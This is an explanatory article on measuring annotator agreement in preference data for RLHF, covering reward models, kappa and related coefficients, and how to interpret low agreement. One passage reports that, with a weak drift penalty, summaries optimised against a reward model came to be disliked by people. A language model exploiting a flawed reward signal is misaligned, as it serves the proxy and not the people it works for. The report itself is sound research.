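# Measuring annotator agreement in preference feedback for language models

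## Preference judgements and what agreement between annotators is meant to show

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in very large collections of text. The model then writes fluently, but its answers may still be unhelpful or unsafe, so developers train it further. Much of this training uses people's opinions. A paid or volunteer annotator (some papers say labeler or rater) reads two outputs for the same input and says which is better, and sometimes by how much. The two outputs and the verdict make up a preference pair. Training a language model on many thousands of these verdicts is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

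In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Defining the reward is easy for a game with a score and very hard for a summary or a piece of advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as replacing the hand-built reward with feedback from people. It traces the modern form to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours; the name RLHF came later. Comparisons suit language well because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out.

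### One preference pair

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to posts from the discussion site Reddit, where many users end a long post with a short summary. The researchers used these as reference summaries, which are human-written summaries that come with a dataset and that researchers treat as model answers. They also had language models summarize the same posts, and paid annotators to choose between two summaries at a time.

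The public code and data page for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) shows one complete record. In it, a poster asking about Dutch law describes a collision at an intersection. According to the post, the other driver was speeding but denies it, and the poster wants to know how to get the speed investigated. A language model wrote the first summary, which is garbled. It mentions "2-3m damage", where the post said that the car had slid two to three metres. The poster wrote the second summary, which reports the suspicion of speeding and asks how to get an investigation.

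Before seeing the post, the annotator had to read both summaries and write down what each seemed to mean. The note on the poster's summary reads "Unclear what happened." After reading the post, the annotator still chose that summary and entered 8 on a nine-point confidence scale. The next stage of training uses the post, the two summaries and the choice, but not the confidence rating or the notes.

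### From choices to scores

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to give an output a score, such that the scores predict what annotators prefer. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already summarise posts and added a final layer that produces a single number. To connect scores with choices they used the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

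P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The chance that an annotator prefers A depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and larger leads approach 100% without reaching it. Adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, which is why Liu and colleagues advise reading the scores only as comparisons and rankings. The summarisation team chose the zero point by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

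Suppose an untrained reward model gives the garbled car-accident summary a score of 1 and the poster's own summary a score of 0 (both scores are invented). The formula then gives the annotator's actual choice, the poster's summary, a probability of 27%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 1.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would rise to 73% and the penalty would fall to 0.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty across the whole dataset, which in this project contained 64,832 comparisons.

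The reward model can then replace the annotators. The language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the new model drifted far from the original one, partly because a reward model is trained only on summaries of a certain kind and its scores for very different ones may be worthless. They also tested weaker penalties. As the penalty weakened, annotators liked the summaries more at first and then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

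Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. With or without a reward model, any standard of quality reaches the language model only through the annotators' choices. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to somebody who can read only the summary, and they gave annotators written criteria such as clarity, accuracy and concision. But they also told annotators that there are no firm rules for weighing one criterion against another, so each choice still rests on a person's judgement.

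### Why researchers ask a second annotator

Annotators' labels cannot be checked against an answer key, as exam answers can. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if the true label were available for every item, nobody would need annotators. Researchers therefore ask a second person the same question. If two people working separately choose the same summary, the choice probably has something to do with the summaries, and less to do with one person's mood or a misclick. This check is easy to run because it needs only a set of items that several people have labelled.

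The set of pairs labelled by more than one annotator is often small. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one choice per pair to cover as many pairs as possible, but drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. In their training data, two annotators who saw the same pair chose the same summary 72% of the time. Two annotators choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 72% is less impressive than it first sounds.

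*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methods sections gave no agreement statistics. Teams that do calculate agreement do not always do so for scientific reasons. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects and found that many doubted high agreement was the best sign of quality, but pursued it anyway because outsiders tend to expect a high number before they take the data seriously.

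Which check to use depends on what the annotators produce, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sorts the available measures by type of task. Three checks matter most for feedback on summaries:

- For choices between outputs, researchers calculate kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce.
- For highlighted passages or written comments, where two people seldom pick exactly the same words, they use a text-similarity score such as BERTScore.
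- They also compare annotators' work with reference summaries, to see whether the points that annotators marked as important appear in a summary that somebody else wrote.

Chen, Dodda and Yang (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, used all three on summaries of conversations.

A reference summary is one person's text and may be a poor one, so it is not a reliable answer key for preference judgements. When Stiennon and colleagues moved from Reddit to news articles, their annotators clearly preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. This surprised the researchers, who went back to 20 cases in which the preference was strong. The annotators had judged sensibly, because in 13 of these cases the reference summary left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that the article did not. The references came from "highlights"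 on the news sites, which were often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

### Agreement for a bad reason

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, the degree to which a measurement would come out the same if repeated, from validity, the degree to which it captures what it is supposed to capture. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, but a high agreement figure is easy to mistake for evidence of validity.

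If two annotators are short of time and always choose the longer summary, they will agree on every pair. A third annotator with the same habit would agree with both, so the measurement is perfectly repeatable, but it measures length. A reward model fitted to their choices would give high scores to long summaries regardless of their quality.

Length matters to real annotators too, though they are not that crude. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that a language model had written to three levels of quality. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers picked the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time, and each lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and had returning lawyers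 judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better document, assuming that extra length helps a good document as much as brevity hurts it.

Yang and colleagues rightly stop short of calling the preference for longer documents a bias. Careful legal work covers exceptions and details, which makes documents longer. A lawyer who favours the longer document may be responding to its length or to the exceptions it covers, and the 66.2% agreement is compatible with both.

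Estimates of length bias in other datasets vary. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence that longer answers are over-represented among those annotators chose, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were only slightly longer. The Reddit project falls in between. Controlling for length reduced annotators' preference for the trained model's summaries over the reference summaries by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. The reward model was more biased towards length than people were. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

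Length is the easiest shared habit to measure, but Harvey and colleagues list others: annotators can all misunderstand the concept, start from the same flawed assumption, or misread a vague instruction in the same way. Reliability still matters, because if the answer depends heavily on who is asked, a single label is a poor measure of any common standard. High agreement is therefore necessary for a valid measure of a common standard, but not sufficient. With preferences, it is also unclear whether a common standard exists.

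### What disagreement can mean

Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which seven annotators compared two summaries of a post. In the post, a woman planning her wedding says she is anxious about shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears she will break down in the shop and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming to help. She also has trouble with her bridal party. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B says only that she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers consider A inaccurate because she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. They consider B accurate but think it misses the general sense of the post. Four annotators chose A and three chose B.

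The researchers picked this pair from ten disputed ones because it clearly shows the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't typical. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a four-to-three vote fits best with a score lead of about 0.29 for summary A, or a 57% chance that an annotator prefers it. But most pairs in the dataset have only one label, which can't show a near tie, so the training procedure pushes the two scores apart just as it does for the car accident.

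The seven annotators may have split because some of them were careless. An annotator who skimmed the post could easily miss that A misstates it. The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed tended to see errors as honest mistakes, caused by fatigue or by shortcuts such as judging from keywords. If such mistakes explain the split, one answer is better than the other, and training the annotators or collecting more votes should show which.

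Annotators may also disagree because some of them have no settled preference. The task requires a choice, so they make one based on whatever catches their attention at that moment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research on this point, beginning with a 1964 study by Converse in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. An annotator without a settled preference might choose the other response next month, and combining such votes mostly produces noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete texts is often easier than stating a political opinion, and that many annotators have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. They expect the problem mainly with unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

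The remaining possibility is a stable difference of taste. Some readers will not accept a false statement and will always choose B, while others want a description of the whole situation, even if it is slightly imprecise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. If this is why the seven annotators split, nobody has made a mistake, and a majority vote discards the views of three of them. Harvey and colleagues warn in a footnote that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when the task is to state a preference.

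In practice, the explanations for disagreement overlap. Annotators may seem to differ in taste when they have answered different questions. Asked which reply is more "helpful", one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on, and each may be consistent from day to day. Clearer instructions would help in such cases, but dismissing annotators would not. Yet Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom Harvey and colleagues cite, found managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and declined to pay them.

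## How Fleiss kappa and related coefficients are calculated

Kappa turns a comparison such as the Reddit annotators' 72% agreement against the 50% expected from coin-flipping into one number, the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those annotators chose each side equally often, their kappa was (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44, which is 44% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means that annotators always agreed, 0 means that they agreed as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they agreed less often than that. Several coefficients share this formula and differ mainly in how chance agreement is estimated.

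### Six preference pairs

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two annotators. Joseph L. Fleiss extended it to any number of annotators in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971). His version requires the same number of labels for every item, but different people can label different items, which suits crowdsourced work.

Suppose three annotators each judge six preference pairs, with these invented results:

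| Preference pair | Votes for A | Votes for B | Agreement on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

Three annotators can be matched up in three ways. After a 3-0 vote, all three match-ups agree. After a 2-1 vote, only the two people in the majority agree with each other, so the figure is one third. For any number of annotators n, of whom a chose A and b chose B, the formula is:

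agreement on one item = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

The summaries about wedding-dress shopping, which split seven annotators four to three, score 18/42, or 0.43.

Raw agreement is the average over all items, here (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/3) / 6 = 0.667.

For chance agreement, Fleiss pooled everybody's votes. A received 10 of the 18 votes (55.6%) and B received 8 (44.4%). Two people who ignored the outputs and voted at those rates would both choose A with probability 0.556² = 0.309, and both choose B with probability 0.444² = 0.198. Together that makes 0.506. Therefore:

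kappa = (0.667 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.325

Three people choosing between two labels always score at least one third, because at least two of them must match, so two thirds is less agreement than it sounds. The "chance" agreement of 0.506 is only a benchmark for what voting without reading would have produced, and it doesn't imply that anyone in the example guessed.

### Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi

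Cohen's original kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own voting rate instead of the pooled rate. This matters when two annotators favor opposite options. Suppose Ana chooses A on 70 of 100 pairs, Ben chooses A on 30, and they agree on 60. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which gives a kappa of 0.31. With pooled votes, A and B are equally common, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.20.

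William Scott published the pooled calculation for two annotators in 1955 and called it pi. With two annotators, Fleiss kappa reduces to Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, despite the shared name.

Both methods can be defended. Ana and Ben lean so differently that they could have reached at most 60 agreements, so it seems harsh to give them a lower score. But anyone planning to train a reward model on these labels should care that the label depends so much on which of them received the pair. Pooling is therefore the better choice when annotators come from a large, interchangeable workforce, while Cohen's kappa suits a study of two particular people who label the same items.

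### Partial credit, missing labels and numerical scores

Annotators often say how much better an output is, on a scale such as "A much better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Ordinary kappa counts any mismatch as a complete disagreement, even when two people differ only on "much" or "slightly". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version with partial credit. Researchers give each combination of labels a penalty and calculate:

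weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is usually the number of steps between the labels (1, 2 or 3) or its square (1, 4 or 9). The choice has a large effect. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs, each using all four labels equally often. They match on 40 pairs, differ by one step on 52 and by two steps on 8. Ordinary kappa is 0.20, while weighted kappa is 0.46 with step penalties and 0.66 with squared penalties. A published weighted kappa is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't say which penalty it used.

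Krippendorff's alpha, named after Klaus Krippendorff, handles datasets in which some items have two labels and others have five. It also accepts any measure of distance between labels, so it works for categories, ordered scales and numbers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha leaves out items with only one label, because there is no second label to compare it with. It also corrects for small samples by basing expected disagreement on draws of two different votes from the pool, so that no vote is compared with itself. For the six pairs, this raises expected disagreement from 0.494 to 0.523 and gives an alpha of 0.36, compared with a kappa of 0.325. The gap between alpha and kappa equals (1 − kappa) divided by the total number of votes, so with a thousand votes it is below 0.001.

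If annotators give each output a numerical score, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = item variance / (item variance + annotator variance + error variance)

Item variance is the spread in scores that comes from some outputs being better than others. Annotator variance comes from some annotators scoring more generously than others. If item variance is 2, annotator variance is 1 and residual variance is 1, the coefficient is 0.50. A researcher who cares only about how annotators rank the outputs may leave out annotator variance, which gives 0.67. One who plans to average three annotators' scores may report the reliability of the average, which is 0.75 with annotator variance included. All three are called intraclass correlations, so it's worth checking which one a paper reports. Preference pairs avoid the generosity problem, since a generous annotator still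 has to choose one of the two outputs.

These coefficients are closely related. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues note in *Beyond kappa* (1999) that an intraclass version of kappa is algebraically equivalent to Scott's pi. Fleiss and Cohen linked weighted kappa to the intraclass correlation in 1973. The two are nearly equal when weighted kappa uses squared penalties and the sample is large.

### When one label is much more common

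Suppose two annotators each choose A 90% of the time and agree on 85% of items. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.17. The same 85% agreement gives very different values of kappa as the labels become less balanced:

| Share of A labels, both annotators | Chance agreement | Kappa at 85% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
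| 80% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.17 |

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990. Kappa is low in the bottom row because the annotators hardly agree on which items deserve the rare label, B, although some researchers now treat the paradox as a defect that excuses a low figure. Out of 200 items, the annotators both chose A on 165, both chose B on 5, and split on 30. At least one of them chose B on 35 items, and they agreed on only 5 of those. Almost all of their 85% agreement comes from items where both chose A.

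In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) tested a method, later renamed CLEV, for having language models grade other models' answers to factual questions. For comparison, three graduate students marked the same answers right or wrong, with 300 answers for each combination of model and question set. Their Fleiss kappa was above 0.93 for most combinations, but it was 0.456 for DeepSeek-V3 on trivia questions, a figure Badshah and Sajjad label "κ paradox" in their table. In that case, the students' reported agreement was 90.0%, and their majority vote marked 94.3% of the answers correct.

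Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the students judged another model, Llama 3.1, on the same trivia questions. They marked 94.7% of its answers correct, which is just as unbalanced, but their kappa was 0.935, with a reported agreement of 99.0%.

The reported percentages fit the share of answers on which all three students agreed. Raw agreement between two students, the quantity in the kappa formula, would then be about 93% for DeepSeek and 99% for Llama. Working backwards from the published figures gives these counts:

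| Model | All three marked correct | All three marked wrong | Students split |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 264 | 6 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 | 282 | 15 | 3 |

The students disagreed on five times as many of DeepSeek's answers as they unanimously marked wrong. With balanced labels, 93% agreement would have meant a kappa of about 0.87, so the imbalance lowered kappa considerably. But calling the result a paradox hides the real difficulty the students had in agreeing on which of DeepSeek's answers were wrong.

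Other coefficients calculate chance agreement differently. Scale AI, a company that sells annotated data, describes the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. For the annotators who choose A 90% of the time, this gives a coefficient of 0.70 instead of 0.17. *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) points out that the paradoxes affect Scott's pi as well as Cohen's kappa, and introduces the AC1 coefficient. With two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at twice the product of their shares. Here that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives a coefficient of 0.82.

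AC1 also has a serious weakness. Two annotators who each chose A on a random 90% of items, without reading any of them, would agree 82% of the time. Their kappa would be 0, as it should be, but their AC1 would be 0.78. It seems safer to report kappa with the raw agreement and the label frequencies, so that readers can see why kappa is low when it is.

### Why random order helps

Researchers can easily keep preference labels balanced by randomizing which output in each pair is called A. Suppose annotators prefer a new model's output to an old model's 90% of the time. If researchers record each choice as "new" or "old", the labels split 90/10, which lowers kappa. If they instead assign A by coin toss, the new model's output is A half the time. The share of A choices is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, whatever the difference in quality.

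When the texts are labelled by random position instead of by model, chance agreement falls to 0.50, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, even though the judgements are the same. With labels by model, kappa measures whether annotators agree on the exceptions, the pairs in which the old model did better, while with random positions it also counts their agreement that the new model is usually better. Labelling by random position is usually more relevant to training data, because a reward model also has to learn that general preference and is not given labels for which model wrote each text.

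Researchers must toss the coin once per pair, not once per annotator, or at least convert everyone's answers to the same A and B before comparing them. Random order doesn't stop annotators from habitually choosing the first output. If all annotators see a pair in the same order and choose the first output 70% of the time, chance agreement is 0.58, and kappa discounts some of the agreement that the habit produces. A clear departure from 50/50 after randomisation is therefore a warning sign of this habit.

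### Scale points and ties

Kappa also depends on how many labels annotators can use. Suppose two annotators each find the right label 85% of the time and otherwise pick one of the wrong labels at random. With two equally common labels, they agree on 74.5% of items and their kappa is 0.49. With five equally common labels and the same accuracy, they agree slightly less often, on 72.8% of items, but their kappa is 0.66 because matching by chance is much less likely.

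On rating scales, however, people mostly confuse neighbouring points rather than making random errors, so extra labels can lower kappa. In *CTISum*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of summaries of cyber-threat reports and asked five experts to rate 50 of them from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Fleiss kappa was 0.37, and it rose to 0.61 when the researchers merged 1 with 2 and 4 with 5.

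The paper gives the number of times that experts used each rating, which is enough to recover the missing figures:

| | Five ratings | Three merged ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 60% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 37% | 59% |
| Fleiss kappa | 0.37 | 0.61 |

No expert gave a 1, so merging 1 with 2 changed nothing. The whole increase came from pairs of experts who had given the same summary a 4 and a 5, which made up about 60% of all disagreements. Peng and colleagues reasonably point out that these experts all considered the summary good. The merged figure supports the claim that experts can tell good summaries from middling ones, but not that they can tell good from very good, a distinction they often drew differently. Weighted kappa would have kept all five points and given partial credit for ratings that were close. Researchers should choose their categories in advance, since someone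 who tries several groupings after seeing a low kappa can usually find one that makes agreement look better.

Merging labels can lower kappa. Suppose two annotators use three labels equally often and agree on 80% of items, for a kappa of 0.70. If they never confuse the first two labels with each other, merging those two removes no disagreements but raises chance agreement from 0.33 to 0.56, so kappa falls to 0.55.

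Ties add a further difficulty because annotators may disagree about when to use them. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, had people compare two summaries of a news article for factual accuracy. They could choose a winner or mark the two as equally factual or equally non-factual. Three annotators judged the same 50 comparisons, and their kappa was 0.309. Cao and colleagues suspect that the tie options caused the low agreement. When both summaries contained errors, some annotators chose the one with fewer errors, as the guidelines asked, while others marked both as non-factual.

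Kappa was 0.615 on the items where all three annotators chose a winner. This is not strong evidence against offering ties, because the published figures are consistent with a subset of only 19 of the 50 items. These are probably the comparisons with the clearest difference in accuracy, and people would agree on them more often under any set of labels. To learn how the tie options affected agreement, the researchers would have had to make annotators choose a winner on all 50.

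Showing annotators the summaries in random order didn't balance the labels in this study either, because the labels recorded a win or a loss for the researchers' own system. In the main evaluation, that system won 39.3% of comparisons with a standard model and lost 23.3%.

### How precise is a kappa?

A different sample of items would have given a somewhat different kappa. The usual approximation for its standard error, which goes back to Cohen's 1960 paper, is:

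standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p is raw agreement and n is the number of items. About 95% of the time, the true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For the six preference pairs, the standard error is 0.39, so the kappa of 0.325 is compatible with anything from worse than chance to perfect agreement. With 100 pairs, balanced labels and a kappa of 0.35, the standard error is 0.09 and the range is about 0.17 to 0.53. Narrowing that range to 0.30 to 0.40 takes about 1,350 pairs. The standard error is 0.19 for the 19 items in the factuality comparison on which every annotator chose a winner.

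The approximation can overestimate the standard error because it treats each item as a single agreement or disagreement, which is accurate only with two annotators. With three, each item's agreement score averages three pairwise comparisons, so it varies less. Using the observed spread across the six items reduces the standard error from 0.39 to about 0.30.

The simple formula for kappa's standard error treats chance agreement as a known number, although researchers estimate it from the same labels. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) found that the formulas then in the literature were wrong and seemed to give values that were too large, and they published corrected ones. The correction makes no difference when labels are balanced. For 100 items with 90/10 labels and 85% agreement, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.20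 and the corrected formula gives 0.14.

A standard error that is too small is more worrying, because it makes a kappa look more certain than it is. This happens when items are not independent. Suppose researchers collect 400 preference pairs by taking four from each of 100 prompts. A vague prompt may cause disagreement on all four of its pairs. If agreement on pairs from the same prompt has a correlation of 0.3, the 400 pairs carry only as much information as about 210 independent ones, and the true standard error is 38% larger than the formula gives. Counting each comparison between two annotators as a separate item also makes the standard error too small.

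The formula also fails when agreement is perfect in a small sample. If two annotators agree on all ten items, it gives a standard error of zero, even though two annotators with a long-run agreement of 75% would agree on all ten about 6% of the time.

Finally, n is the number of items, not annotators, so the standard error describes what would happen if the same annotators, or others just like them, judged more pairs. Researchers often want to know how well a new group of annotators would agree. Resampling whole prompts and whole annotators, instead of single labels, gives a more realistic range when there are dozens of annotators, but if there are only three, adding more items does little to show how a fourth would have voted.

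## What a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4 implies

The experts who rated cyber-threat summaries on five points reached a kappa of 0.37, and the annotators who compared news summaries for accuracy reached 0.31. Researchers often describe such values with a word like "fair", taken from published scales, but different scales give the same kappa different labels.

### The verbal scales

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed the best-known scale for interpreting kappa. They called a kappa below 0 "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They wrote that these divisions were "clearly arbitrary" and offered them only as benchmarks for discussing one example.

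In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients (kappa 0.21) and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients (kappa 0.30). Landis and Koch wrote their scale for this example, and it labels both kappas "fair", although the two specialists agreed on fewer than half of the patients in each group.

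Fleiss suggested a stricter scale in 1981, with equally arbitrary cut-offs: poor below 0.40, fair to good up to 0.75, and excellent above that. McHugh, writing for health researchers in 2012, objected that the usual reading of kappa might make a score as low as 0.41 acceptable in medicine. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how consistently clinicians read blood-flow tracings, gives McHugh's alternative scale: 0.21 to 0.39 is "minimal", 0.40 to 0.59 "weak", 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate" and 0.80 to 0.90 "strong". The stakes in medicine are a good reason to want higher agreement, but they don't explain why "moderate" should start at 0.60. McHugh also accepts that some things are harder to record consistently. Two people will rarely disagree about whether a patient survived, but they may well disagree about how red the skin around a wound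 is, and choosing the better of two summaries is more like judging redness.

Klaus Krippendorff's cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.67 come from content analysis, where researchers label texts by hand and then look for correlations between the labels. According to *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008), he remarked in 1980 that such correlations tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Random errors weaken correlations. If two variables have a true correlation of 0.5, the expected correlation in the data is 0.40 when each has a reliability of 0.8, and 0.18 when each has a reliability of 0.36.

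Jean Carletta brought these cut-offs into computational linguistics in 1996, and many researchers in the field have aimed for 0.8 ever since. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that Krippendorff had been very tentative about 0.67, and that by 2004 he considered even 0.8 a rather low standard.

| Scale | Verdict on a kappa of 0.36 | Basis for the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
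| Landis and Koch | Fair | Arbitrary benchmarks for one medical example |
| Fleiss | Poor | Rule of thumb |
| McHugh | Minimal | Higher stakes in health research |
| Krippendorff | Too low even for tentative conclusions | Weak correlations in content analysis |

None of these scales was designed for preference judgements. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics guide, advises that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. Sampling error is another reason not to rely on the scales' labels. With 100 preference pairs, the margin of error around a kappa of 0.35 runs from "slight" to "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

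### Converting kappa back to raw agreement

The number is easier to interpret as a percentage. When annotators choose between two outputs in random order, chance agreement is about 0.50, and the formula for kappa simplifies to:

kappa = 2p − 1, where p is raw agreement

A kappa of 0.3 therefore means that two annotators agree on 65% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.4 means 70%.

This shortcut works only for balanced choices between two options. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy (2026)*, three evaluators graded the relevance of engineering documents as 0, 1 or 2. Two pairs of evaluators had the same kappa, 0.36, but one pair agreed on 72.8% of items and the other on 77.2%. With a balanced two-way choice, a kappa of 0.36 would mean 68% agreement. If both annotators instead chose the first option 90% of the time, it would mean 88% agreement.

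### Three explanations for the same kappa

Suppose a team collects preference pairs in random order and finds a kappa of 0.36. Mistakes, missing preferences and differences of taste could each produce that kappa alone.

**Fallible annotators.** One output in each pair really is better, and each annotator identifies it 80% of the time, making mistakes independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right (0.8² = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2² = 0.04). That adds up to 68%, so kappa is 0.36. If q is the chance that an annotator is right, the general formula is:

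kappa = (2q − 1)²

On this account, kappas of 0.3 to 0.4 correspond to annotators who are right 77% to 82% of the time. They agree on only about two pairs out of three because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. But the formula gives 0.36 whether q is 0.8 or 0.2, so annotators who were wrong 80% of the time would agree with each other as often as annotators who were right 80% of the time.

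A kappa of 0.36 can arise if annotators all see which output is better on 36% of the pairs and have no preference on the other 64%. They choose at random on the unclear pairs and agree half the time, so raw agreement is 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. In this case, kappa equals the share of pairs on which the labels contain any information.

**Divided taste.** On every pair, 80% of people prefer one output and 20% the other, and each person would give the same answer next month. Two people picked at random are both in the majority with probability 0.64 and both in the minority with probability 0.04, so raw agreement is again 68%.

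The remedy depends on the main cause of the disagreement. If annotators are making mistakes, more careful work would help. If the pairs are unclear, the team might do better to label them as ties. If annotators have different tastes, the team would have to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

### Which further data would separate them

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability (whether one person gives the same label again), replicability (whether different people working independently give the same label), and accuracy (whether labels match a trusted standard). Kappa between annotators measures replicability. Instability in individuals' labels also lowers it, so a low kappa doesn't show whether annotators disagree with each other or with their own earlier labels.

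Adding a third annotator to each pair can't separate the three explanations. With two options and three annotators, every vote is either 3-0 or 2-1, and the raw agreement rate already determines the share of each. At 68% agreement, 52% of votes will be unanimous whatever the cause.

The explanations predict different vote splits once five annotators label each pair. Fallible annotators should split 4-1 on about 42% of pairs. If most pairs are unclear, 4-1 splits should be half as common, because the clear pairs produce 5-0 votes and the unclear ones, where each vote is a coin toss, often produce 3-2 votes. A hundred pairs would usually be enough to see the difference.

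Divided taste produces the same vote counts as fallible annotators, so the team would also need to put the same pairs to the same people again:

| Explanation | 4-1 splits among five annotators | Same annotator repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fallible annotators | 42% | 68% |
| Unclear pairs | 20% | 68% |
| Divided taste | 42% | 100% |

The 68% for fallible annotators holds only if their mistakes are independent each time they label. An annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will repeat the same mistake and look like one with a stable preference. Asking annotators to explain their choices might reveal the misunderstanding.

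Repeats are unnecessary in one case, when the same fifth of the annotators is in the minority on every pair of responses. Those annotators will almost always agree with each other and almost never with the rest, so a table of agreement between every two annotators would show the two groups.

Comparing annotators with a trusted standard would be more informative, since fallible annotators should match it 80% of the time. But Krippendorff notes that such standards are rarely available. For matters of taste, comparing annotators with a standard the researchers wrote only shows which annotators share the researchers' taste.

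### What a majority vote gains

Teams often respond to low agreement by collecting several labels per pair and keeping the most common one. This works well when annotators disagree because they make mistakes. If each annotator is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, since all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. A majority of five is right 94% of the time.

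On unclear pairs, each annotator's choice is effectively random, so the majority vote of three annotators is random too. The team pays three times as much for a label that looks more reliable but contains no more information.

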